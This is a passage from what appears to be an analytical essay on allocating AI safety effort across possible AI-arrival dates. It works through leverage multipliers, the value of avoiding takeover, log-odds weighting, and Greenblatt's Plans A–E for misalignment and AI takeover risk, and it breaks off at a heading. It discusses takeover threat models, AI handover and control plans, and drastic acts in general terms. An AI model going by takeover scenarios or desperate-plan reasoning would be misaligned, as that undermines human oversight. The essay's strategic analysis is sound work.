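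The answer is less certain if the degree keeps helping after 2036, when 40% of the important decisions are still to come. If the 40% boost lasted indefinitely, starting work would still come out ahead, 103 to 82, with Levin's multipliers. With the milder multipliers it would lead by only 95 to 91, too close to mean much.

Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and he thinks the arguments for higher figures are about as good as those for lower ones. The highest multiplier is nine times the lowest. Neglect alone could justify that spread if the field grew quickly. Effort growing at 25% a year would increase ninefold in about 10 years, while at 10% a year it would take 23 years.

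The calculation also isn't independent evidence for Greenblatt's view, since Levin took the importance figures from him and cites him for the leverage arguments. Someone who repeats it with their own numbers could mistakenly count the same reason twice, for example by giving the years after 2036 both a low importance and a low multiplier because they expect others to have solved the main problems by then.

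Levin doesn't want everyone to abandon slower plans, and he thinks the field's present division of effort may not be far from what his figures imply. He considers a degree fairly flexible because it still helps if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. The case is weaker for research aimed at a specific late future, since other people may do it anyway and researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then.

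### What success would be worth

Levin's multipliers cover how much a person could change the outcome, but not how much the world would gain from avoiding takeover at different dates. The two sets of stakes used earlier address that second question. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, the "Will" and "Mia" of those estimates, wrote the Forethought note in January 2026 to show that the answer could change where effort has the most leverage.

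They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, the world is much like today's, and one of the current leading American companies very likely does it. Progress then speeds up sharply, mostly through better software, and no binding international agreement is in place. The AI safety community has plenty of money but little time to spend it.

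If automation happens by the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, though China might, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Society will also have had nearly a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have time to use large numbers of human-level AI workers for safety work.

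MacAskill and Taylor distinguish *takeover impact*, the good done by making AI takeover less likely, from *trajectory impact*, the good done by improving a future in which humans keep control. To estimate the stakes for takeover impact, they assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and multiply the chances of avoiding four things that could prevent one:

- fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources
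- another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers
- power going to people whose values wouldn't become good enough even after careful reflection
- good values losing out anyway, because people stop reflecting too soon or can't strike bargains with those who want something different

Each probability assumes that the world has already avoided AI takeover and the earlier problems on the list. MacAskill and Taylor set a fifth factor to 1, which leaves out any further difference between the dates.

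| Chance of avoiding the problem | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power without good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
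| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about power shows where such numbers come from. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of the same advantage and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. The total risk of extreme concentration of power is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2035 she expects the American coup risk to fall to 10%, but China's chance of gaining that advantage to rise to 30%, and then to 50% by 2045.

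Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. With 0.157, project C from the earlier example would still come last on her stakes, but by a smaller margin.

Both of them think the future is most valuable if automation comes in 2035. Dividing the products gives the extra risk reduction that would make up for the lower value of the 2027 future:

- Taylor: 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29, so 29% more risk reduction
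- MacAskill: 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54, so 54% more

Suppose someone could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 future. For early work to have more leverage, they would need to lower the risk in the 2027 future by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. Both value the 2045 future even less, and their published figures imply thresholds of 1.93 points for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Using 0.157 lowers Taylor's 2045 threshold to about 1.75 points. None of these thresholds account for the probability of each future.

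Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two factors that are hardest to judge. The later date raises MacAskill's estimate by 8% through the first factor, but by about 22% through better values and 21% through better reflection and bargaining. Taylor calls her numbers for those two factors illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the last one. The thresholds are best read as examples of how large the effect might be.

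The low estimate for the 2045 future depends heavily on assumptions about China. Forethought reasons that China will have had time to make its own advanced chips, and that its industrial strength will matter more if progress then depends on building more chips. Forethought considers authoritarian influence the main reason late futures are worth less. A reader who expects the United States or other democracies to keep their lead, or who is less worried about Chinese leadership, would rate 2045 higher. MacAskill and Taylor had expected late futures to be the most valuable before they tried to estimate their value, and they say their main point is that people should consider the value of success at all.

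### Different advice for different people

Forethought's advice depends on the kind of work. It finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would reduce enough extra risk in the 2027 future to pass the 29–54% threshold, so it advises them to focus on that future. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, the field will be short of skilled people, and there won't be time to train many more.

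Donors, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well before 2027, because new projects need time to grow. If AI arrives later and progress is slower, they might be able to pay for huge numbers of AI systems to do research, all equally skilled and available without a hiring process. Forethought therefore thinks donors should focus on futures where AI arrives closer to 2035, which fits the earlier point that neglect matters less to people whose resources can grow.

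People who work on trajectory impact should perhaps focus on futures where AI arrives as late as 2045. Their work only matters if humans avoid AI takeover, which is probably more likely if AI arrives later. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in an early future and 95% in a late one, the same improvement would be worth 1.58 times as much in the late one (95 / 60). The recommendation is tentative because MacAskill and Taylor aren't sure whether people could improve the future more by then. People would understand the problems better and probably have more money, but they might have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

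The advice also goes out of date. According to Forethought's summary, work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated 2 to 10 years from now. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when MacAskill and Taylor wrote in January 2026, but in December 2026 it is only about one year away. If full automation comes then, someone already running a monitoring team may still have great leverage, but someone who needs a year of training has very little. When AI arrives early, each useful person matters more because the work is neglected, but fewer people can be useful because there is less time.

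### Where Ord and Greenblatt disagree

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates, because he thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to be reasonably confident in a narrow range. He still wants society to prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least ready. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. He suspects the AI safety community already does plenty, and may even be betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

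Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but still thought that most people, or at least most of the field's labour adjusted for quality, should focus on early arrival. He and Ord disagree partly about probability. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years, while Ord gave a 20% chance of transformative AI in the same period. Some of that gap comes from their definitions, because Ord's event is more demanding. The decision-importance figures that Greenblatt endorsed imply that about 29% of the important decisions would come before March 2031, assuming an even spread within each period. That is much closer to Ord's 20%, although the two figures measure different things.

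The rest of the disagreement is about leverage. Ord accepts that early work is more neglected, and says that in some cases this matters more than the chance that a slow project comes too late. But he thinks the best slow projects can be so much more valuable than the alternatives that they are still the better choice. Greenblatt puts more weight on early futures being easier to target and riskier, and on how early work transfers.

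To estimate roughly how much each case could matter, we can divide the future into AI arriving within five years and AI arriving later, and assume that effort has three times as much leverage in the early case, as Levin does for the years before 2029. Neither Ord nor Greenblatt has endorsed that multiplier for this division.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Early weight with equal leverage | Early weight with three times the leverage |
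|---|---|---|
| Ord: 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Greenblatt: 50% | 50% | 75% |

With Ord's probability, the leverage multiplier raises the weight on early futures from 20% to 43%. Switching to Greenblatt's probability without the multiplier raises it to 50%, so on these numbers the disagreement about leverage matters about as much as the one about probability. Early futures get most of the weight under Ord's probability only if effort has more than four times as much leverage in them as in late ones, while under Greenblatt's any leverage advantage is enough.

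Ord's and Greenblatt's practical advice is also more similar than it looks. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines. This guess applies only to people whose best option was slow to begin with. If that were 60% of people, about 30% of all people would still do slow work, and most would work on quicker projects, which is roughly what Greenblatt recommends.

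Greenblatt is most sympathetic to an objection about goals. If much of the field's work should aim to make the future better, beyond preventing takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI arrives late, then fewer people should focus on early arrival. Greenblatt says he doesn't currently accept either premise but is very uncertain about both. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively accept the second premise. Better forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle the first premise, because it depends on how much better the future could be and whether anyone can improve it.

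## Should plans assume a future in which success is possible?

Delaney's pessimist plans for late arrival because humanity is more likely to survive in that case. If early arrival means certain defeat, work aimed at it is wasted. But someone who took this reasoning far enough would end up working on futures that will go well without them. In 2022 and 2023 several people argued about how strongly a plan should favour futures in which success is possible, and their arguments lead to a fairly exact answer.

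### Dignity and outs

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a post announcing a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was unattainable, he suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival.

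Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of success and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to L whatever p was before. Yudkowsky counts each doubling as one "bit" of dignity.

The idea goes back to a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, about a company that builds trading drones without taking security seriously. Coral, a security expert, puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks some tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Both chances of success round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large. Plotting the chance of success against log-odds gives an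 S-shaped *logistic curve*, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%.

People who think they are at the bottom of that curve can work for years without seeing their percentage chance of success move, but they can still increase their log-odds. Yudkowsky also cared about log-odds because, if some surprise made the problem easier, people could take advantage of it only if they had already prepared.

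Log-odds can also help people with very different forecasts agree on the value of a piece of work. A commenter who put the risk of doom at 20% imagined a breakthrough that would cut it to 10%, and supposed that Yudkowsky might think the same breakthrough would cut it from 99% to 98%. These reductions differ by a factor of ten in percentage points, but they amount to 1.2 and 1.0 doublings of the odds of survival.

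Much of Yudkowsky's post warned about people who argue that everyone is dead anyway if their clever scheme can't work, so they should act as if it will. Yudkowsky thought that the futures in which humanity survives mostly contain people who kept facing the facts and so were ready for unexpected luck. People who assume away one unpleasant fact tend to assume away the next. He also expected alignment to be so unforgiving that a scheme which looks 40% likely to work at first glance has no chance in practice, and he thought that desperate schemes usually do harm.

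Within days, Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An *out* is an unlikely development that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage will usually lose, so they should work out which cards could still save the game and play as if one of them will turn up.

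For Ladish, playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, for instance by searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptional researchers or devising policies that would slow the race between developers. He didn't mean that people should bet on one particular scheme.

Much of the discussion that followed was about motivation. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail. A commenter who preferred Yudkowsky's version thought that people who had accepted bad odds early would stay calmer when the danger was close. Ladish and the commenter could both be right, since people may react differently to bad odds.

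Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, disputed the premise that survival is so unlikely. He argued that "success without dignity" is possible, and put humanity's chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Roughly human-level AI might be easy to align, or developers might align it with simple measures, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous. The safe AIs could then do alignment research, help enforce standards and outnumber any misaligned ones. Karnofsky compared society's likely response to a mosquito net with holes, which can still prevent malaria.

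He admitted that the picture was vague and that each step could fail. But if he is right, many ordinary improvements are worth making, including better relations with regulators and the public. People who think only a miracle can help, by contrast, tend to care about little except buying time and finding geniuses.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questions Yudkowsky's near-certainty based on his record. Its author had the impression that confident, dramatic beliefs about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. That is a reason to give his forecast less weight, but it doesn't show where his argument about alignment fails.

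### Which median?

In January 2023, Ladish asked in *When you plan according to your AI timelines* whether to plan around the median future or the median future in which humanity eventually solves alignment. He gave a 70% chance of AGI within 20 years, defining AGI as a system with much more power to control events than human civilisation has. He thought that in more than 80% of the futures where people succeed, they will have gained more than five extra years, perhaps by agreeing to hold off on building AGI or by building a limited AI that helps them negotiate for more time.

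Ladish's median among the successful futures was about 30 years away, though he called this a very cursory estimate. He proposed giving those futures more weight when planning strategy.

The date is late in those futures partly because of people's efforts. Ladish wrote that if people get 30 years, it will mostly be because they worked for the extra time, so he still saw a lot of urgency. Someone who relaxed because the successful futures were long would be relying on time that nobody had yet secured.

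Yonatan Cale replied that using any median seemed like a mistake, which is the earlier objection to planning for a single future. For example, nobody should ignore a 10% chance that a new Covid pandemic will be extremely lethal.

Jackson Wagner suggested looking at the futures on the boundary between success and failure. Effort can't help in a completely doomed future and isn't needed in one that goes extremely well. It matters most where humanity barely solves alignment in time, or almost fails to reach a needed international agreement, just as a vote matters most in a close election. Wagner applied this only to altruistic work. Personal decisions, such as whether to have children or how much to save for retirement, need a different logic. Ladish likewise used his ordinary median for the things he wanted to do before he died.

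*Different senses of alignment by default* calls the futures Wagner had in mind "affectable worlds", meaning those where people's choices most affect the outcome.

### Where effort changes the outcome

With a little calculus, Wagner's answer becomes precise. Solving the definition of log-odds for p and differentiating gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

So if a small piece of work adds an amount ε to the log-odds, it raises the chance of success by about ε × p(1 − p). This is the risk reduction R(f) in the formula for expected impact. If the same work adds the same ε in every future, and the stakes are equal, each future deserves a weight proportional to

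P(f) × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success in that future. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when success is as likely as not, 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and about 0.001 at 0.1%. If Karnofsky's 10% is right, then, the same work does about 90 times as much good as it would if humanity's chance were 0.1%.

A threshold model gives the same result. Suppose humanity succeeds if the quality of its safety work exceeds an unknown level of difficulty. A little extra work changes the outcome only if humanity would otherwise fall just short. If your uncertainty about the gap follows a logistic distribution, the probability density at the threshold is p(1 − p).

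Suppose there are three possible futures, with different numbers from those used earlier for projects A, B and C. Early arrival has a 40% probability and a 10% chance of success if it happens. Middle arrival has a 40% probability and a 50% chance of success, and late arrival has a 20% probability and a 90% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.42, or 42%.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
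|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Weight if you assume success | 9.5% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Weight if you assume failure | 62% | 34.5% | 3.5% |
| Weight by effect of effort | 23% | 65% | 12% |

Assuming success means dividing each future's contribution to the 42% chance of success by 42%, so late arrival gets 0.18 / 0.42 = 42.9%. Assuming failure means doing the same with the 58% chance of failure. Weighting by effect means multiplying each future's probability by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success in that future, and then rescaling the results (0.036, 0.100 and 0.018) so they sum to 1.

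Planners who assume success give the late future more than three times the weight it would get if they weighted futures by how much effort changes the outcome, because most successes there would happen without that effort. Assuming failure instead gives the early future too much weight, since most failures there would happen despite the effort.

In Ladish's terms, suppose the three arrival dates are 3, 10 and 30 years away. The ordinary average date is 11.2 years. Among the successful futures it is 17.9 years, but if you weight the futures by effect it is 10.7. In this example the later date suggested by assuming success is entirely misleading about where to direct effort, and the ordinary average is close. That agreement is an accident of these numbers, since a pessimist and an optimist can believe the same dates and reach opposite conclusions:

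| Chances of success (early, middle, late) | Early weight | Middle weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: 1%, 10%, 50% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Example above: 10%, 50%, 90% | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Optimist: 50%, 90%, 99% | 72% | 26% | 1% |

So Delaney's pessimist has a reason to plan for late arrival, provided that success in that case is still in doubt. If they thought late arrival practically guaranteed survival, they should plan for a less safe future instead. Conversely, an optimist has a reason to prepare for futures that are worse than they expect.

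The weights in this example also depend on the effort being small. An effort large enough to double the odds everywhere would raise the chances of success from 10% to 18.2%, from 50% to 66.7% and from 90% to 94.7%. The weights would then be 30%, 61% and 9%, because a large push moves the early future partway up the steep part of the curve.

Ladish's point about buying time also still applies, because the weights treat the probabilities of the three futures as fixed, and some work changes them. Moving one percentage point of probability from the early future to the late one would raise the overall chance of success by 0.8 points. Achieving the same gain without changing the dates would require raising the odds of success by about 5% in every future. A slowdown agreement could be an out that makes the late future more likely, although AI delayed by a treaty might not be as safe as AI that simply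 took longer to invent.

Log-odds are a good measure of progress but a poor final goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone trying to maximise average log-odds would refuse it. They might even avoid finding out which of the two chances was real. A defender of log-odds replied that they are a short-term guide, useful while small gains can build on each other, and that the long-term aim is still a higher probability of survival.

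### When effort works differently

A year of work may not add equally to the log-odds in every future. For small efforts, the general weight is P(f) × p(1 − p) × k(f), where k(f) is how far the work moves the log-odds in that future. In the first example, the early future would outweigh the middle one if the work moved its log-odds more than about 2.8 times as far, perhaps because few other people had time to help. For the late future to outweigh the middle one, the work would have to move its log-odds more than about 5.6 times as far.

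Assuming success gives the correct weights for one kind of work. Suppose success needs several independent parts to all function, and you can raise one part's chance of functioning by, say, 2% of its current value in every future. The overall chance of success then also rises by 2% of its current value, so the gain is proportional to p and the correct weights are 9.5%, 47.6% and 42.9%.

It is right to assume failure when planning a backup. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of rescuing humanity whenever everything else has failed, the gain is 1% of 1 − p, the chance that everything else fails. The weights are then 62%, 34.5% and 3.5%, so a backup should be designed mainly for the early future. Emergency monitoring inside a careless company might be close to a pure backup, while a component of a larger alignment scheme might be closer to the previous case. If the work instead added the same number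 of percentage points in every future, you would use the original probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

A 50% chance of success in the middle future might mean that the result is finely balanced. It might also mean that alignment is either easy or practically impossible and you don't know which, in which case effort makes much less difference.

Suppose the middle future is really an even mixture of cases with a 95% chance of success and cases with a 5% chance. Its overall chance is still 50%, but p(1 − p) is 0.0475 in both kinds of case instead of 0.25. If the other two futures stay as they were, the weights become 49% early, 26% middle and 25% late, and the middle future loses its lead. In general,

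average of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average chance of success and Var(p) is its variance across the cases you have lumped together. Before deciding that a future is on the boundary, you therefore have to split it by anything that would largely settle the outcome, such as whether current alignment methods work on very capable systems. I would expect this to change real plans more than the exact shape of the curve does. Replacing the logistic distribution with a bell curve changes the original 23%, 65% and 12% only to 27%, 60% and 13%.

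All these weights also treat each future as a success or a failure. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects this picture, in which most outcomes are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. ("Maxipok" is the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome.) Events this century could fix values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time, and people might influence which ones last. So in a future with a 99% chance of avoiding takeover, there is little room for takeover impact but perhaps plenty for trajectory impact.

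### Reasoning as if your vote decides

Wagner's comparison with elections has a well-developed theory behind it. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) start from a problem with auctions. Several companies bid for an oil lease, each with private information about its value. If every company bids its own estimate, the winner has probably paid too much, because everyone else's estimate was lower. A sensible bidder therefore asks what must be true if its bid wins, and a voter should likewise ask what must be true if her vote decides the election.

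In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. The uninformed voters are 90% confident that the alternative is expensive, and at least one other voter knows whether it is.

If all the uninformed voters support the status quo, one of them can decide the election only if somebody has voted for the alternative. The informed voters would vote for it only if it were cheap. So an uninformed voter's choice matters only in the case she considers unlikely, and she should vote for the alternative even though she is 90% confident that it is worse. But if all the uninformed voters did this, each of them would have reason to switch back. In the example, they do best to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters.

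The voter has changed her vote, but she still thinks the alternative is probably expensive. A planner can likewise use the weights of 23%, 65% and 12% to choose a project, while still using 40%, 40% and 20% to forecast when AI will arrive. The planner can use both sets because the weights are the probabilities of the three futures given that a small piece of effort decided the outcome. They come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each future's probability by the chance that the effort would be decisive there.

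Ordinary people can manage some of this reasoning. In the experiments reported in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), participants adjusted their votes as if they knew about the curse, though not by quite enough. Their task was easier than planning AI safety work, since the experimenters controlled the probabilities and payoffs.

Assuming that your work matters can change how valuable you expect the future to be, as well as how much weight you give each scenario. Trammell (2018) pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* that the average value of the future may differ from its value in the cases where you prevent a catastrophe. If humans are naturally peaceful, they are unlikely to destroy themselves in a war, so work that prevents such a war tends to save futures in which humans are violent, and those may be worth less. Preventing an asteroid strike doesn't have this effect,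 because the chance of a strike doesn't depend on human nature.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humans are peaceful, in which case the risk of a final war is 1%, and a 20% chance that they are violent, in which case the risk is 30%. If you prevent a fixed share of those wars, 88% of the futures you save will be violent (0.060 out of 0.068). If a violent future is worth a fifth as much as a peaceful one, the future saved by averting a war is worth on average 29% as much as a peaceful one, compared with 84% for averting an asteroid strike.

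One reader answered that accidents cause much of the risk from nuclear weapons, and that an accidental war would be weaker evidence about human nature. Trammell agreed that this weakened the contrast. Lukas Gloor had doubts about this kind of reasoning in general. He used it in several places but wasn't sure he ever got a useful conclusion from it, and he found something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the futures in which one's contribution was pivotal.

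Gloor did think it might help in combining projects. Alignment research matters most if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. In that case, some developers would presumably build misaligned AI if nobody stopped them, so the research is more valuable when combined with efforts to make developers careful and to bring safety-minded teams together.

His discomfort seems justified if "pivotal" suggests a single dramatic rescue. Most useful work slightly improves the chances in many futures. Usually nobody could say afterwards which ones it saved, but the calculation depends only on the size of the improvements.

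### Assumptions that pile up

The drone dialogue shows how this reasoning goes wrong. After Coral explains why the project will fail, her friend Amber proposes assuming that everything Coral said is false, because they can only win in a future where it is false. Amber admits that she says this whenever victory starts to seem unlikely enough. Coral replies that she could maybe imagine someone making such an assumption once in a lifetime.

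Suppose a plan needs governments to cooperate, a new alignment method to work and the leading company to adopt it, and each has a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. By the rule derived earlier, to be the better choice the plan has to do more than 37 times as much good if it succeeds as a plan that works in every future. Someone who remembered only the last assumption would think 3.3 times was enough.

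One assumption coming true could also make the others more likely. If a new method were 60% likely to work once governments cooperated, and companies were 80% likely to adopt it if both happened, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4%. The plan would then have to be about seven times as good. Anyone who uses these higher probabilities needs a reason to think the events are linked, because a story in which each step leads to the next can make them seem more closely linked than they are.

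Ladish agreed that people might use outs as an excuse for what Yudkowsky called comfortable improbabilities. But he replied that a convenient assumption is different from something that has to go right for humanity to survive. He expects any workable plan to need several such things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

The arithmetic supports him, as long as it includes the other parts' chances of success. If all three parts of the plan are necessary, raising the chance of one from 30% to 40% raises the overall chance from 2.7% to 3.6%. This gain of 90 basis points is far more than illustrative projects A, B or C achieved. You can work on your part without believing that the other two will succeed, as long as you multiply your gain by the 9% chance that they both do.

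An assumption is safe to make if none of the options you are comparing would do anything when it is false. The probability that it is true then multiplies all their scores equally, so leaving that probability out doesn't change their order. For example, people comparing ways to design a treaty can assume that some government will be willing to sign one. They can't assume this when comparing treaty work with monitoring software, because the software could still help if every government refused.

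The assumption also matters when you compare AI safety with other things you could do. Suppose someone gives 80% credence to a view on which humanity has a 0.1% chance of success and 20% to a view on which it has a 30% chance. If the same work would move the log-odds equally on both views, its average effect on the chance of success, per unit of log-odds, is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.043, and 98% of that comes from the hopeful view. That person should choose between safety projects almost as if the hopeful view were true. But when deciding whether to do safety work at all, they should use 0.043, which is about a fifth of the 0.21 they would get by assuming the hopeful view.

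### Outs that nobody knows about

In many card games, a good player can list all their outs, the cards that would help them. A reader commenting on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that people facing AI can't do this, because some apparent outs may not be real and people may have thought of only a small share of those that exist. The reader suggested imagining someone screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until you fully accepted it.

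This matters because a plan that helps one out can damage others. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of success, with 2 points coming from a known out and 8 from developments that nobody has foreseen. If a bold campaign raised the 2 points to 3 but made the unforeseen developments a fifth less likely to help, their 8 points would drop to 6.4 and the total would fall to 9.4%. The person running the campaign would see only the gain from the known out.

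Another commenter thought that if one of your outs is that things are less bad than they seem, you will usually do better by playing well in general. A third compared the situation to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Ladish replied that finding outs is very hard, but he didn't think this was a different challenge from increasing dignity. He knew of no outs, so he was working on things an out might require and hoping someone would find a good one.

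That answer makes the two slogans very similar. It also favours preparations that would be useful for many different outs, such as trained researchers and trusted institutions. The search can also lead an organisation away from its original speciality. In 2024 MIRI, after years of alignment research, said that policy and communications would probably be higher priorities than research from then on.

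### Drastic acts

A card player loses nothing by trying a desperate move in a game that is otherwise lost, but one commenter pointed out that in real life such a move can have terrible consequences besides failing. A drastic act might justify a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, but perhaps not if it improved them by only 0.02 points. Playing to your outs doesn't encourage people to ask how large the improvement would be.

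Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs does not justify carrying out bad plans. The commenter thought this missed the point, because even if most violent plans are bad, someone might still conclude that the best plan available was violent. Another reader worried that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a slogan could do harm overall even if it misled very few of the people it inspired.

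Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate. He took some comfort in his view that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed people even though it fell far short of what the cult wanted. Ladish was also frustrated at having to include the warning, which he compared to telling people to stand up to bullies but not to murder them.

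The earlier rule for bets that can do harm gives a stronger answer than Ladish's. If a drastic plan depends on the three independent 30% assumptions, the good it does when it succeeds must be at least 36 times the harm it does when it fails. Yudkowsky adds an easily overlooked harm. If worried people lie to keep others calm or to raise money, nobody will have reason to believe them later, when an unexpected chance to cooperate may depend on trust.

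The problem in the oil auction also arises when many people could take the same drastic step and each has privately estimated how much good it would do. The person with the highest estimate is likely to be the one who acts, and that estimate is also the most likely to be too high. Someone who finds that every other informed person has declined to act should treat that as evidence against the plan, and ask the others why they declined before doing anything irreversible.

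## Is it worth preparing plans that need unlikely political support?

Some safety work can succeed only if governments or companies care enough to act on it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, and by how much time that will buys for safety work. He describes five plans, one for each level of will:

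- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation gives developers about 10 years to invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years, which goes into safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AIs, perhaps in a "janky" way.
- **Plan D:** The company barely cares, but a small team inside it has some computing power for safety research and for preparing a handover that is plausibly safe.
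- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. After weighing each plan's risk against its likelihood, he concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### Lowering the risk or changing the odds

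The total risk of takeover is a weighted sum, like expected impact:

total risk = Σ P(plan) × risk under that plan

People can reduce the total risk either by lowering the risk under a given plan, for example by finding better methods for the small team in Plan D, or by making a safer plan more likely, for example by persuading a government to act. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A cuts the total risk by 0.01 × (75% − 7%) = 0.68 percentage points.

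The table compares the two kinds of work using invented probabilities. The risks for B, C and D are also invented, spaced evenly between Greenblatt's 7% and 75%.

| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Share of total risk (points) | Gain from cutting the plan's risk by a tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| B | 10% | 24% | 2.40 | 0.24 |
| C | 25% | 41% | 10.25 | 1.03 |
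| D | 40% | 58% | 23.20 | 2.32 |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15.00 | 1.50 |

The total risk is 51.2%, and cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth would lower that total by 2.32 percentage points. Shifting about 4.5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would achieve the same reduction, but it would mean almost doubling Plan A's chances. Shifting probability from Plan D to Plan C instead would take about 13.6 points.

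Cutting the risk under Plan A by a tenth barely reduces overall risk, because Plan A is so unlikely. Its low probability is therefore a strong reason not to do research that would help only during a ten-year slowdown. It is a weaker reason not to work for the slowdown itself, since moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers overall risk by 68 basis points, however unlikely Plan A was to begin with.

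However, it is usually harder to raise the chances of an unlikely agreement. If a campaign adds a fixed amount to an agreement's log-odds, the p(1 − p) rule from the last section applies, with p as the probability of the agreement. The campaign would then add about 3.4 times as much probability to an agreement with a 20% chance as to one with a 5% chance.

Lowering the risk within a plan is better when the plan is likely and much of its risk is avoidable, especially if the same measure would also help under neighbouring plans. Political work is better when the plans differ greatly in risk and the people in charge are close to changing their minds.

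Progress on one kind of work also changes the value of the other. If researchers cut the risk under Plan E from 75% to 60%, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 53 basis points instead of 68.

The figure of 68 may be too high for another reason. Governments that choose a ten-year slowdown by themselves are probably more competent and more worried than average, which may partly explain the low risk under Plan A. A campaign that barely persuades reluctant governments to agree might produce a weaker agreement. If that agreement left a 25% risk of takeover, each point moved from Plan E would be worth 50 basis points.

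### The AI 2040 deal

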